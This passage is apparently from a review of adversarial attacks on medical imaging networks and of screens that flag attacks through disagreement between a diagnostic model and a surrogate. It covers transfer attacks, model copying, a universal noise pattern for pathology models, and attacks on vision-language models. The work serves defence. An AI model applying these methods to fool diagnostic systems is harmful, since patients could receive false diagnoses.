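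FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1% of the range. Bortsova and colleagues chose this limit because it was the largest that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image. The changes were almost imperceptible on retinal and lymph-node images but visible on chest X-rays. The lead researchers judged visibility by eye and recommended a blinded study with medical experts to settle the question.

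The table gives the diagnostic network's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both architectures. Here the attacker's surrogate learned from the same images as the diagnostic network.

| Network's starting weights | Attacker's surrogate | Retinal | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
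| ImageNet | ImageNet, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Random, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Random, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Random, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet, same architecture | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
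| Random | ImageNet, different architecture | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

For retinal photographs, shared pretraining mattered more than shared architecture in how well attacks transferred. Against a pretrained network, attacks built on a pretrained surrogate with a different architecture cut the AUC to 0.24, while attacks built on a randomly initialised surrogate with the same architecture cut it only to 0.80. When the surrogate shared both pretraining and architecture with the network, the AUC was 0.00, so the network ranked essentially every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one. Chest X-rays showed the same pattern more weakly.

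The result was the opposite for lymph-node images. When the two networks had the same architecture, the AUC fell to 0.61 if both were pretrained and to 0.41 if both started from random weights.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some of the features they learned from the everyday photographs in ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. This would explain why the effect appeared even between different architectures. It would also fit the lymph-node result. Pretraining raised the clean AUC by 0.08 on retinal photographs and 0.03 on chest X-rays but did not raise it on lymph-node patches, so the lymph-node networks may have kept few of those features. Three kinds of image are too few to establish this explanation, but it seems plausible.

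The team also checked that the damage came from the pattern of the adversarial change and not just from added noise. They moved each change's pixel values to random positions, which keeps its strength but destroys its pattern. With randomly initialised networks, the shuffled changes left the average AUC within 0.01 of its clean value on all three kinds of image, while the unshuffled changes cut it to between 0.44 and 0.57. At three times the budget, shuffled FGSM noise alone cut the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, so tests that use large budgets without this control can overstate an attack.

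PGD is usually the stronger attack when the attacker knows the weights, but here, at a budget of 0.02, it cut the average retinal AUC only to 0.56, while FGSM cut it to 0.44. PGD's extra steps may fit the change to the image too closely to the surrogate's gradients. With larger budgets, the order could reverse. When both networks were Inception-v3, Bortsova and colleagues found that PGD at 0.06 cut the retinal AUC to 0.07, compared with 0.30 for FGSM.

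### Private training data

An outside attacker usually can't get the images that a vendor trained on. Bortsova and colleagues simulated this by splitting each collection into two halves with no patients in common. They trained the diagnostic network on one half and the attacker's surrogate on the other, starting both from random weights.

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, training the surrogate on different images weakened the attack. On retinal photographs, the target's AUC under attack was 0.44 when both models were trained on the same half of the images, 0.56 when the surrogate was trained on the other half, and 0.75 when it was trained on only half of that other half. Training the surrogate on the other half instead raised the AUC from 0.41 to 0.67 on lymph-node patches and from 0.48 to 0.56 on chest X-rays. When the architectures differed, changing the surrogate's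 training data as well made a large difference only on retinal photographs.

Both halves still came from the same collection, so an attacker with images from other hospitals might do worse. Bortsova and colleagues pointed out that earlier medical studies, including Finlayson's and Paschali's, gave the attacker the same training images as the target. Those results probably overstate what an outsider could do to a network trained on private data.

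Keeping the training data private protected the diagnostic network less when both it and the surrogate were pretrained. In another test, the diagnostic network learned from only about 3,900 retinal photographs and the surrogate from about 39,000 others. When both started from ImageNet weights, the attack reduced the diagnostic network's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 if the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.45 if it had a different one. Attacks hardly affected networks that started from random weights, but their AUC was only 0.61 without an attack, too low to be of much use to a clinic. With the same architecture, the pretrained networks' AUC fell less on other kinds of image, from 0.69 to 0.58 on chest X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 on lymph-node patches.

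Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of systems that someone may want to manipulate to keep the architecture, starting weights and training data confidential. They also suggest avoiding standard components where this does not reduce accuracy much. For retinal photographs the reduction would be large, since giving up pretraining lowered the clean AUC from 0.94 to 0.86. That loss would affect every patient in exchange for protection that matters only during an attack. Confidentiality may also be hard to maintain. Finlayson and colleagues expected most medical architectures to become public because journals and regulators value transparency.

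The same results can help a hospital choose a defender's surrogate, because the screen depends on attacks failing to transfer from the diagnostic network to the surrogate. Suppose an attacker has full access to a pretrained retinal network and computes the attack on it directly. In the table, attacks from pretrained networks cut the AUC of pretrained networks with a different architecture from 0.94 to 0.24, but cut the AUC of randomly initialised ones only from 0.86 to 0.71. A defender who downloads the usual ImageNet weights may therefore lose most of the benefit of choosing a different architecture. A surrogate trained to imitate the diagnostic network could share even more of its weaknesses, though Bortsova and colleagues did not test this. An attacker may also target both models at once.

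### Training a surrogate on the network's answers

Keeping the design secret helps less when the attacker can query the network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind. MetaMind chose the architecture, kept it hidden and returned only a label for each image.

The team began with 150 images of digits, asked the service for their labels and trained a first surrogate. They then made a new image from each existing one by shifting it in the direction in which the surrogate's output changed fastest:

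$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{y}(x)\big)$$

Here $F_y$ is the surrogate's output for the label $y$ that the service had given, and $\lambda$ is the step size. They sent the new images to the service, added the answers to the training set and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the number of images, so a set of 100 would grow to 6,400 in six rounds. The new images lie where the answer may be about to change, which helps the surrogate learn the service's boundaries. When the team queried the service with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

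The finished surrogate classified only 81% of test digits correctly, but the service misclassified 84% of the digits the team altered with it. Another surrogate, which started from 100 digits the team had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67% accurate, and the service misclassified 79% of the digits altered with it. Similar attacks caused error rates of 96% on a model hosted by Amazon and 89% on one hosted by Google. In a test on traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71% accuracy.

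An attacker can therefore use a rough copy of the network, as long as the copy's gradients point in a useful direction. A defender needs a closer copy, because every disagreement between the two networks on an unaltered scan may raise a false alarm.

The attacks on MetaMind could change each pixel of a digit by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 30 times the share of the pixel range that Bortsova and colleagues allowed. A digit remains readable after such a change, but a radiologist would notice it on an X-ray.

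Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than forcing any wrong answer. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an earlier attack that used several surrogates together against Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. Only 18% of the examples designed to produce a chosen answer transferred. This difficulty gives little protection to a diagnostic network that only decides between "diseased" and "healthy", because there is only one wrong answer to force.

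### Copying medical models

Raj and colleagues designed their method of copying ultrasound networks for an attacker who can make only a few queries. They first trained a copy on the 5,000 images that the original network had labelled. They then used that copy to help label thousands more images that they never submitted to the original, and trained a second copy on all the images. For gallbladder cancer, this raised agreement with the original from 69% to 80% in the best case. The most accurate copy was right on 77% of images, compared with 90% for the original and 70% and 68% for two radiologists.

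A limit on queries would probably not stop this. A hospital that reads 500 scans a day sends its device 5,000 in ten days, so an insider could collect that many answers through ordinary use. Raj and colleagues also tested three defences that distort the network's outputs to mislead anyone copying it. None consistently reduced the copies' accuracy, and when the copies did become less accurate, the original usually did too.

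The study did not use the copies to make adversarial examples. The digit and traffic-sign results suggest that copies of this quality could produce examples that fool the original models, but fidelity alone is not enough to infer how often they would.

Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, copied CheXagent, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, without using any medical images. Everyday photographs produced repetitive reports that mentioned few diseases, so the attackers had a separate language model write more varied ones. They used FGSM on their unfinished copy to alter each photograph so that the copy would produce one of these reports. They then submitted the altered photographs to CheXagent. The changes transferred well enough that CheXagent produced more varied reports, which the attackers used to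 train the copy further.

The researchers scored each report by how well its medical findings matched those in a reference report. On one public set of X-rays, CheXagent scored 20.7 and the best copy scored 18.7. That copy had an advantage because it used CheXagent's own design, with a general-purpose language component in place of the medically trained one. A copy built from an unrelated model scored 15.6. Shen and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such a copy to prepare further attacks on the original, but they measured only the quality of the reports.

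### Shared foundation models

Developers increasingly build medical systems on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and adaptable to many tasks. If many products share a few foundation models, or use models trained in similar ways, an attacker may not need to copy any particular product.

The attacker's surrogate doesn't have to be a medical model. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six models that answer written questions about images, including two medical models and two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The surrogates were four public versions of CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text. The attack left the diseased area of each scan untouched and adjusted only the background, until the surrogates' internal description of it resembled that of an image carrying a false diagnosis.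 It also tried to draw the model's attention away from the diseased area.

Another language model then rated how far each answer had shifted towards a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The attack scored 0.79 against the open model InternVL and 0.68 against BioMedLlama, a medical model. It scored between 0.46 and 0.48 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 against MedVLM-R1, the other medical model, so medical training alone did not determine how well a model resisted the attack. These ratings do not measure how often the attack transferred. In a simpler test on 100 chest X-rays, the attack made BioMedLlama choose the wrong class more than 90% of the time.

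The budget was about 6% of the pixel range, several times what Bortsova and colleagues used. When Ghosh and colleagues reduced their budget to under 2%, the score against another open model, Qwen, fell from 0.74 to 0.43. They also expect the attack to work less well on pathology slides, which have little background to alter.

In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a single fixed pattern of faint noise that disrupts several pathology foundation models. These models convert each piece of a slide into a list of features, which a small classifier uses to identify the tissue. The team adjusted the pattern until it changed the images' features as much as possible. They did not need to know what diagnosis the features would later be used to make.

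Wang and colleagues developed the pattern on one model, UNI2-h, and tested it on new images of bowel tissue in nine classes. UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12%, about the same as guessing. The same pattern cut the accuracy of Prov-GigaPath from 96% to 49% and that of Virchow2 from 97% to 26%, although neither model was used to make it. On a separate collection of tumour images, accuracy fell by about 20% across the models tested. Since the pattern is the same for every image, an intruder could add it at one point in a hospital's system without computing anything for each patient.

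To keep the pattern from fitting UNI2-h too closely, Wang and colleagues randomly hid parts of the images and switched off some of the model's internal connections while computing it. Without these measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models. Developing the pattern on several models at once also made it transfer more broadly but do less damage to each model used. Demontis and colleagues described the same trade-off for irregular surrogates.

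If a hospital used one of these models for diagnosis and another as a defender's surrogate, both could fail on the same slide, though they might still disagree. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern did not push the models towards one particular wrong answer, and that it changed the probabilities for the nine tissue types differently from model to model. A screen that compares the full set of probabilities could therefore detect an attack that has fooled both models.

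## How does disagreement between two models reveal an attack?

Comparing two models can reveal an attack if a change to an input, made to fool the diagnostic network, affects the surrogate less or pushes it towards a different answer. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) calls this approach "prediction inconsistency" and contrasts it with detectors that test the statistics of a whole set of inputs and with detectors trained on examples of attacks.

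In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) trained simple models to imitate image classifiers and compared three rules for flagging an attack. Their images were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small everyday photographs, none of them medical.

### Three rules for raising an alarm

Let $p_j(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to answer $j$ for image $x$, and $q_j(x)$ the probability that the surrogate gives. The label rule flags an image when the two models choose different answers:

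$$\arg\max_j p_j(x) \neq \arg\max_j q_j(x)$$

The distance rule adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities (the $\ell_1$ or L1 distance) and flags the image if the total passes a threshold $t_d$:

$$d(x) = \sum_j \big|p_j(x) - q_j(x)\big| > t_d$$

The distance is 0 when the outputs are identical and 2 when each model is certain of a different answer.

The confidence rule looks only at the surrogate. It flags the image if the surrogate's highest probability is below a threshold $t_c$:

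$$\max_j q_j(x) < t_c$$

Feldsar and colleagues included this rule because they expected an attack to leave the surrogate with low confidence, even when it does not cause the surrogate to give a different answer.

Suppose a network gives a scan a 0.92 probability of being healthy and a 0.08 probability of being diseased, while the surrogate gives 0.30 and 0.70. The models differ by 0.62 on each probability, so the distance is 1.24. The table compares this scan (A) with three other invented ones.

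| Scan | Network (healthy, diseased) | Surrogate (healthy, diseased) | Same diagnosis? | Distance | Surrogate's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.92, 0.08) | (0.30, 0.70) | No | 1.24 | 0.70 |
| B | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.46, 0.54) | No | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| C | (0.97, 0.03) | (0.60, 0.40) | Yes | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| D | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.03, 0.97) | No | 1.90 | 0.97 |

With a distance threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of 0.75, all three rules flag scan A. Scan B looks like an ordinary borderline case. The label rule flags it even though the two outputs are nearly the same, but the distance rule does not. On scan C, the surrogate gives the same label as the network but with much less confidence, so the label rule does not flag it and the other two rules do.

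Scan D shows a weakness in the confidence rule. The two models disagree almost completely, but the surrogate's confidence is high, so the rule does not flag the scan. If the surrogate resisted every attack, the confidence rule would be useless and the label rule would be very effective.

### Simple surrogates, thresholds and votes

Feldsar and colleagues chose surrogates that work very differently from a deep network, in the hope that attacks on the network would affect them differently. They used five kinds of "shallow" model, which lack a deep network's many layers:

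- k-nearest neighbours finds the training images most similar to the new one and takes their most common label.
- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the image's features.
- Gaussian naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate clue and combines the clues into a probability.
- Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to probabilities, like the toy network in the first section.
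- A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between two classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible.

Each surrogate learned from the network's predictions, and the team tried three kinds of input. The first was the raw pixels. The second was a histogram of oriented gradients, which summarises edge directions in each small part of the image. The third was the network's activations just before its final layer, compressed to between 16 and 64 numbers.

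On CIFAR-10, surrogates that used pixels or edge directions were too inaccurate to be useful, so Feldsar and colleagues reported results only for those that used activations. A hospital can't read the activations of a sealed device, and medical scans are usually far larger and more detailed than CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The hospital would probably need a deep surrogate instead.

The label rule has no threshold. For the distance and confidence rules, Feldsar and colleagues ran unaltered training images through the models and set each threshold at the value that flagged 5% of them. On new CIFAR-10 images, the false-positive rate was 5.9% for the distance rule, 7.3% for the confidence rule and 4.1% for the label rule.

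The team also combined several surrogates by voting, flagging an image if at least $n$ of them flagged it. If two surrogates each independently flag 5% of clean images, a one-vote rule flags 9.75% of clean images and a two-vote rule flags 0.25%. Requiring more votes also lets more attacks through. Five kinds of surrogate can form 31 groups, and the researchers picked the best group for each rule using 300 adversarial images from each attack, then tested it on the other 700. Compared with the best single surrogate, voting hardly helped on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it raised a score that combines detection and false positives by up to 10.5 points out of 100.

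### What the three rules caught

Feldsar and colleagues attacked each network in 23 ways. Twelve attacks computed a separate change for each image, and eleven applied the same pattern to many images. The attacker knew everything about the network but did not account for the surrogates. The team also tested an attacker who did account for them.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results as percentages. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a very small change that produces a wrong answer, while DeepFool tries to push the image just across the model's nearest decision boundary. PGD here could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column averages seven kinds of attack.

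| Detector | False-positive rate | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | PGD at 0.2 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label rule | 4.1 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 19.9 | 75.5 |
| Distance rule | 5.9 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 100 | 87.9 |
| Confidence rule | 7.3 | 53.5 | 57.3 | 100 | 82.3 |
| Label and confidence rules combined | 4.7 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Feature squeezing | 3.0 | 96.1 | 93.9 | 0 | 39.2 |
| MagNet | 7.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 100 | 79.4 |
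| PixelDefend | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 97.3 | 40.6 |
| Subset scanning | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 100 | 58.9 |

The label rule caught most of the subtle attacks but only a fifth of the PGD attacks at this strength. The distance rule caught all of those PGD attacks but did worse on the subtle ones. Combining the label and confidence rules worked better than any single rule, probably because the two fail on different images, as with scans C and D. The published overall detection rate for this combination is 98.26%, but that seems to be a misprint, since the rates for the separate attacks average 93.26%.

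The label rule's failure on PGD may come from the surrogates' use of the network's activations. A strong attack could push those activations so far towards the wrong class that the surrogate chooses it as well. The distance rule can still catch such an image. If the network is certain of its answer $y$, so that $p_y = 1$, the distance simplifies to

$$d(x) = (1 - q_y) + \sum_{j \neq y} q_j = 2(1 - q_y)$$

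Feldsar and colleagues used a distance threshold of 0.39 for logistic regression on CIFAR-10. If the network is confident in its answer, the rule then flags the image whenever the surrogate gives that answer a probability below about 80%, even if it is also the surrogate's top choice.

The perfect scores on PGD are a poor guide to medical attacks. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of the pixel range, 20 times the share that Bortsova and colleagues allowed on medical images. An attacker who wants to get past a radiologist would have to make subtler changes, so the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool results are probably a better guide. The distance rule missed almost a third of those attacks.

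### Comparison with rival detectors

The four competing methods in the table don't use a surrogate. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and checks whether the network's output changes. MagNet does something similar, but reconstructs each image with a network trained on clean images. PixelDefend estimates how probable the image is under a model of clean images. Subset scanning looks for groups of unusually high activations inside the network.

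Feature squeezing was the best detector of subtle attacks on CIFAR-10 but caught none of the PGD attacks. Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce the better results that its developers had published, and suspected that the two teams had generated the attacks differently. However, *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar weakness. Against PGD with a budget of about 3% of the pixel range, feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.57 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on ImageNet, where it usually rated the altered images as less suspicious than the clean ones. Han and colleagues explain that squeezing can change the model's prediction less for a strongly attacked image than for an ordinary one.

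Surrogates did less well on handwritten digits. With a fairly simple network, the three rules caught 89% to 92% of attacks, compared with 96% to 100% for the rival defences. With a deeper network, the rules caught 98% to 99%, about the same as feature squeezing and slightly more than MagNet. On pictures of clothing, the distance and confidence rules each caught 98%, while the best rival, MagNet, caught 92%. Feldsar and colleagues suggest that surrogates may work better for deeper networks, but they regard this as a hypothesis for future work.

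The paper's main argument for surrogates is that the method rarely fails completely. By contrast, PixelDefend and subset scanning each caught under 10% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, and feature squeezing caught almost none of the strong ones. The label rule is an exception, since it caught only 19.9% of PGD attacks, though the combined rule avoided this failure. Every detector did poorly against one universal attack that brightened the whole image. On CIFAR-10, none caught more than 66% of it, and the combined rule caught 48%.

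These results also depend on the defender knowing which attacks to expect, since the researchers chose each group of surrogates using examples of all of them. When they chose the groups using only Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, FGSM or saliency attacks, all three rules were poor at detecting PGD on CIFAR-10. Choosing with examples of PGD or a closely related attack came closest to the best results. A defender with no examples could use one SVM instead. On digits and clothing, that worked about as well as the chosen groups, but on CIFAR-10 the confidence rule's combined score fell from 89 to 84.

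A hospital might also want to know about failed attacks, because they could mean that someone is preparing a better one. The label rule is poor at detecting them, because the two models usually still agree when the altered image doesn't change the network's answer. It flagged between 2% and 7% of failed attacks on images of digits and clothing, while the confidence rule flagged at least 86%.

The SVM that used activations usually detected attacks better than the other surrogates, even though it was not the most accurate copy of the network. As the toy surrogates in the first section suggested, a defender therefore can't choose a surrogate by fidelity alone.

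### Earlier ways of comparing models

Earlier teams also compared models, but they differed on how to turn two or more outputs into a decision. In Bagnall and colleagues' groups of five models, each model ranks the possible answers, giving 0 to the most likely, 1 to the next, and so on. The system adds up the ranks for each answer, and the lowest total is the disagreement score. If four models put "cat" first and the fifth puts it second, the score is at most 1. A high score means that the models don't agree on a likely answer, so the system rejects the image. The threshold was 2 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10.

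On CIFAR-10, this method caught 99.8% of FGSM attacks, but only 49% of attacks that repeat FGSM in small steps, 43% of DeepFool attacks and 68% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. The attacker in these tests had access to the whole group of models but tried only to cause a wrong answer, not to avoid detection.

A weaker attacker, who ignored the group, did surprisingly well. The system flagged only 6.4% of this attacker's Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 and classified half of the remaining images correctly. On digits it flagged only 3.4% but classified 82% of the images correctly, so most of those attacks had little effect. The CIFAR-10 result is more worrying because it suggests that models trained to disagree on random noise can still agree on many adversarial examples.

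Monteiro and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a trained classifier. They joined the outputs of two independently trained networks into one list (20 numbers for ten classes) and trained an SVM to tell whether the list came from a clean or an altered image. The SVM can learn to distinguish normal disagreements, such as those over a cat that looks a little like a dog, from abnormal ones. The defender needs examples of attacks to train it.

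The team increased each change only until it caused a mistake, which kept the altered images close to the originals and made detection harder than in many other studies. Half of the attacks targeted one network and half the other. On CIFAR-10, the judge caught 93% of FGSM attacks, 94% of attacks that repeat FGSM, 97% of saliency attacks and 91% of DeepFool attacks. Its accuracy on an even mix of clean and altered images was between 91% and 93%. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 7% to 11% of the clean images, more than the 5% that Feldsar and colleagues aimed for.

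The judge also detected attacks that were not in its training data. When Monteiro and colleagues trained it on one of the four gradient-based attacks and tested it on another, its accuracy was at least 89% on CIFAR-10 and at least 78% on digits. Training it on blurred images instead worked much less well, with accuracy as low as 67% against DeepFool on CIFAR-10. A defender therefore seems to need examples of real attacks for training, but not necessarily of the attack they will face.

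*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a triplet network as the second model. An ordinary classifier learns to give each image a label, whereas a triplet network learns to place similar images close together and classifies a new image by looking at its neighbours. The system flags an image when the two models' probabilities are far apart. *Detecting adversarial examples via prediction difference for deep neural networks* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) also uses differences in prediction as the warning sign.

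Alam and colleagues returned to the plain label rule and focused on making the second model different, training it on images cut into overlapping blocks and shuffled. Using nine blocks instead of four caught more attacks, but it also made the second model less accurate and flagged more clean images. On CIFAR-10, the original network was 92.0% accurate, compared with 89.5% for a second model trained with four blocks and 86.6% for one trained with nine. With four blocks, the label rule caught 63% to 72% of attacks and flagged 17% to 24% of clean images. With nine, it caught 75% to 79% and flagged 26% to 31%.

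Alam and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the image intact. They identified the pixels that most affected the original network's output and the neurons that responded most to those pixels. They then trained a second network of the same design with those neurons' weights held at zero, so that it had to rely on other features. On CIFAR-10, this caught 64% to 68% of attacks but also flagged 28% to 31% of clean images. At 500 scans a day, a 28% false-positive rate would mean 140 false alarms, too many for a radiology department to keep checking.

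### Successors since 2025

Han and colleagues use a simpler disagreement score. They take the network's answer $y$ and measure how much probability the second model withholds from it:

$$I(x) = 1 - q_y(x)$$

A hospital could use this score even if its device returns only a label, because all the probabilities come from the second model. When the network is certain of its answer, the L1 distance is exactly twice this score, so both measures rank images in the same order. The rankings differ when the network is less certain. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues found average AUCs of 0.993 for their score and 0.990 for the L1 distance when the network had ordinary training. After adversarial training, which made the network less confident, the average AUC stayed at 0.993 for their score but fell to 0.789 for the L1 distance.

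The choice of second model strongly affected whether the two models disagreed. When PGD made a standard convolutional network, VGG19, misclassify other CIFAR-10 images as aeroplanes, a second convolutional network usually gave "aeroplane" a high probability too. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave it a low probability, as did a convolutional network with adversarial training. As in the medical transfer tests, a second model too similar to the first was poor at revealing attacks.

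With a vision transformer as the second model, the average AUC over ten attack settings was 0.993 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on ImageNet. The perturbation limits were closer to those in the medical studies, with PGD limited to 0.4% or 3% of the pixel range. These AUCs are still likely to be optimistic for a hospital, because Han and colleagues selected images that the protected network had classified correctly, which excludes many of the clean images that would cause false alarms. On CIFAR-10 the transformer was 98.4% accurate and the network 92.2%, so the two must disagree on at least 6% of all clean images. A hospital with a second model that much more accurate than its diagnostic network would probably use it for the diagnosis.

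Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, look for disagreement within one network. Their method uses two measures to compare the network's internal features for an image with the average features of each class. One measure responds to small changes spread over many features, and the other counts the features that differ by a large amount. The method flags the image if the two measures match it to different classes. Li and Shoukry prove that a change of limited size can't fool both measures at once under certain conditions, including that both measures agree on the clean image and that the classes' average features are far enough apart.

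On the full CIFAR-10 test set, where those conditions don't always hold, the method caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of the images it flagged were attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of everyday photographs, it caught 94%, but only 71% of the flagged images were attacks. The method doesn't need a second model, but it requires adjusting the network's weights and replacing its final layer, which a vendor could do but a hospital could not.

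### The limit when there are only two diagnoses

All of these classification tests used at least ten classes, while many diagnostic networks choose between two answers. This makes a large difference to the label rule. Suppose that an attack fools the diagnostic network on 1,000 scans, and that 300 of those also fool the defender's surrogate, a transfer rate of 30%. With only two diagnoses there is only one wrong answer, so on those 300 scans both models give the same wrong diagnosis and the label rule raises no alarm. It can catch only the other 700. If $r$ is the transfer rate from the network to the surrogate, the detection rate is

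$$D = 1 - r$$

A transfer rate of 30% therefore caps the label rule at 70%, however the defender sets up the rest of the system.

With more classes, two fooled models may still give different wrong answers. Let $s$ be the share of doubly fooled images on which the wrong answers match. The detection rate becomes

$$D = 1 - rs$$

With two classes, $s$ is always 1. With ten classes, $s$ would be 1/9 if the surrogate's wrong answers fell at random among the nine available. About 33 of the 300 scans would then escape detection, for a detection rate of 97%. Real mistakes are less random, since a fooled model is more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a lorry. If the answers matched on a third of the scans, the detection rate would be 90%. The same transfer rate can therefore give a detection rate of 70% in a two-class task and 90% or more in a ten-class one, so the usual benchmarks can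 make the method look better than it is. Alam and colleagues' measure of success includes this advantage, because it counts an attack as successful only if both models give the same wrong label.

Having ten classes does not guarantee the advantage. The label rule flagged 19.9% of the PGD images, so on about 80% of them both surrogates gave the same wrong answer as the network.

The surrogate's ordinary errors lower the two-class limit further. Suppose the surrogate misclassifies a healthy scan as diseased while the network classifies it correctly. The screen raises a false alarm, but if an attacker then changes the network's output to "diseased", the models agree and the alarm stops. A surrogate that is 90% accurate and unaffected by attacks would therefore miss up to 10% of them.

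Early medical transfer tests suggest how low the limit could be. In the two-answer tasks that Finlayson and colleagues used, when images were altered to attack one network, a second, nearly identical network correctly classified almost none of the retinal photographs and only 38% of the skin photographs. If a hospital used the second network as its surrogate, the label rule would catch only about those shares of the attacks.

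The distance rule can partly overcome this limit. On scan C, both models gave the same diagnosis, but their probabilities differed enough to raise an alarm. The rule has less information to use in a two-class task, because each model's two probabilities add up to 1. Each output is therefore equivalent to a single number, and the distance is twice the difference between the two models' probabilities of disease. A trained judge like the one Monteiro and colleagues used would receive only two numbers instead of 20. If an attack makes both models give a diseased eye a 98% probability of being healthy, their outputs are the same as for many healthy eyes, and comparing them can't reveal the attack.

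More detailed outputs can help reveal an attack even when it fools both models. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compared two models that processed the same street scenes for automated driving. One drew boxes around objects and the other traced their outlines. Two findings match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of the first model's findings that match and the share of the second's. If the first model finds 10 objects, the second finds 8, and 7 match, the shares are 0.70 and 0.875 and the score is 0.78.

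Attacks often transferred between models that shared the same type of image-processing core. An attack on one object detector cut a related segmentation model's accuracy score from 19.8 to 1.5. The two models still made different mistakes, such as reporting different numbers of nonexistent motorcycles, and the consistency score for pairs like this fell as low as 0. When PGD could change each pixel by up to about 6% of the pixel range, the AUC for detecting it was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of models and above 0.95 for most.

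Medical networks that outline tumours or organs also produce detailed outputs, so a similar comparison might work for them, though Chen and colleagues did not test medical images. A network that outputs only "diseased" or "healthy" produces no such detail to compare.

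## How well does a second model screen medical images, compared with other detectors?

Nearly all tests of disagreement between models have used digits, everyday photographs or street scenes. A limited search covering X-rays, CT, MRI, retinal and skin photographs, pathology slides and ECGs found one study that detected attacks on medical images by comparing classifiers' outputs. Its extra classifiers were not independent of the diagnostic network. Dong and colleagues describe a few medical studies that use distillation to train a network that is harder to fool, not to screen its inputs. Researchers have tested other kinds of detector on medical images more often, and some of these detectors did very well.

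### Disagreement inside one medical network

The direct test comes from Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*. A vision transformer passes an image through a series of blocks, each of which refines the description from the block before. Almalik and colleagues found that attacks disturb the early blocks much less than the later ones. They attached small classifiers to the early blocks and compared their outputs with the transformer's final answer, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

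$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Here $q$ is the set of probabilities from an early classifier and $p$ is the set from the transformer. Suppose that for a diseased eye the early classifier gives a 0.90 probability of disease and the transformer gives 0.98, so the divergence is 0.08. If an attack cuts the transformer's probability to 0.02 and leaves the early classifier's at 0.90, the divergence rises to 3.20. The system computes the divergence between each pair of classifiers, squares the values, adds them up and takes the square root. It flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

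The team used 7,000 chest X-rays, labelled normal or tuberculosis, and 3,662 retinal photographs, labelled normal or diabetic retinopathy. The attacker knew everything about the transformer but nothing about the added classifiers. For attacks that fooled the transformer, AUC averaged 0.93 for PGD, two variants of it and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but was only 0.76 for FGSM on retinal photographs. Detection was weaker when the team included failed attacks and very small changes.

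The study doesn't report a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, but another of its experiments suggests that false alarms could be a problem on retinal photographs. When the transformer and five early classifiers voted on the diagnosis, accuracy on unaltered X-rays was 94.6%, close to the transformer's own 96.4%. On unaltered retinal photographs, the vote was right only 85.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the transformer alone. The vote and the transformer must therefore have disagreed on at least 12% of those photographs, and a screen that flagged every disagreement would have flagged all of them.

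It is unclear what these results imply for a separate surrogate. The early classifiers take their input from the same blocks that the attack passes through, so they may be easier to mislead than an independent model. They also need access to the network's internals.

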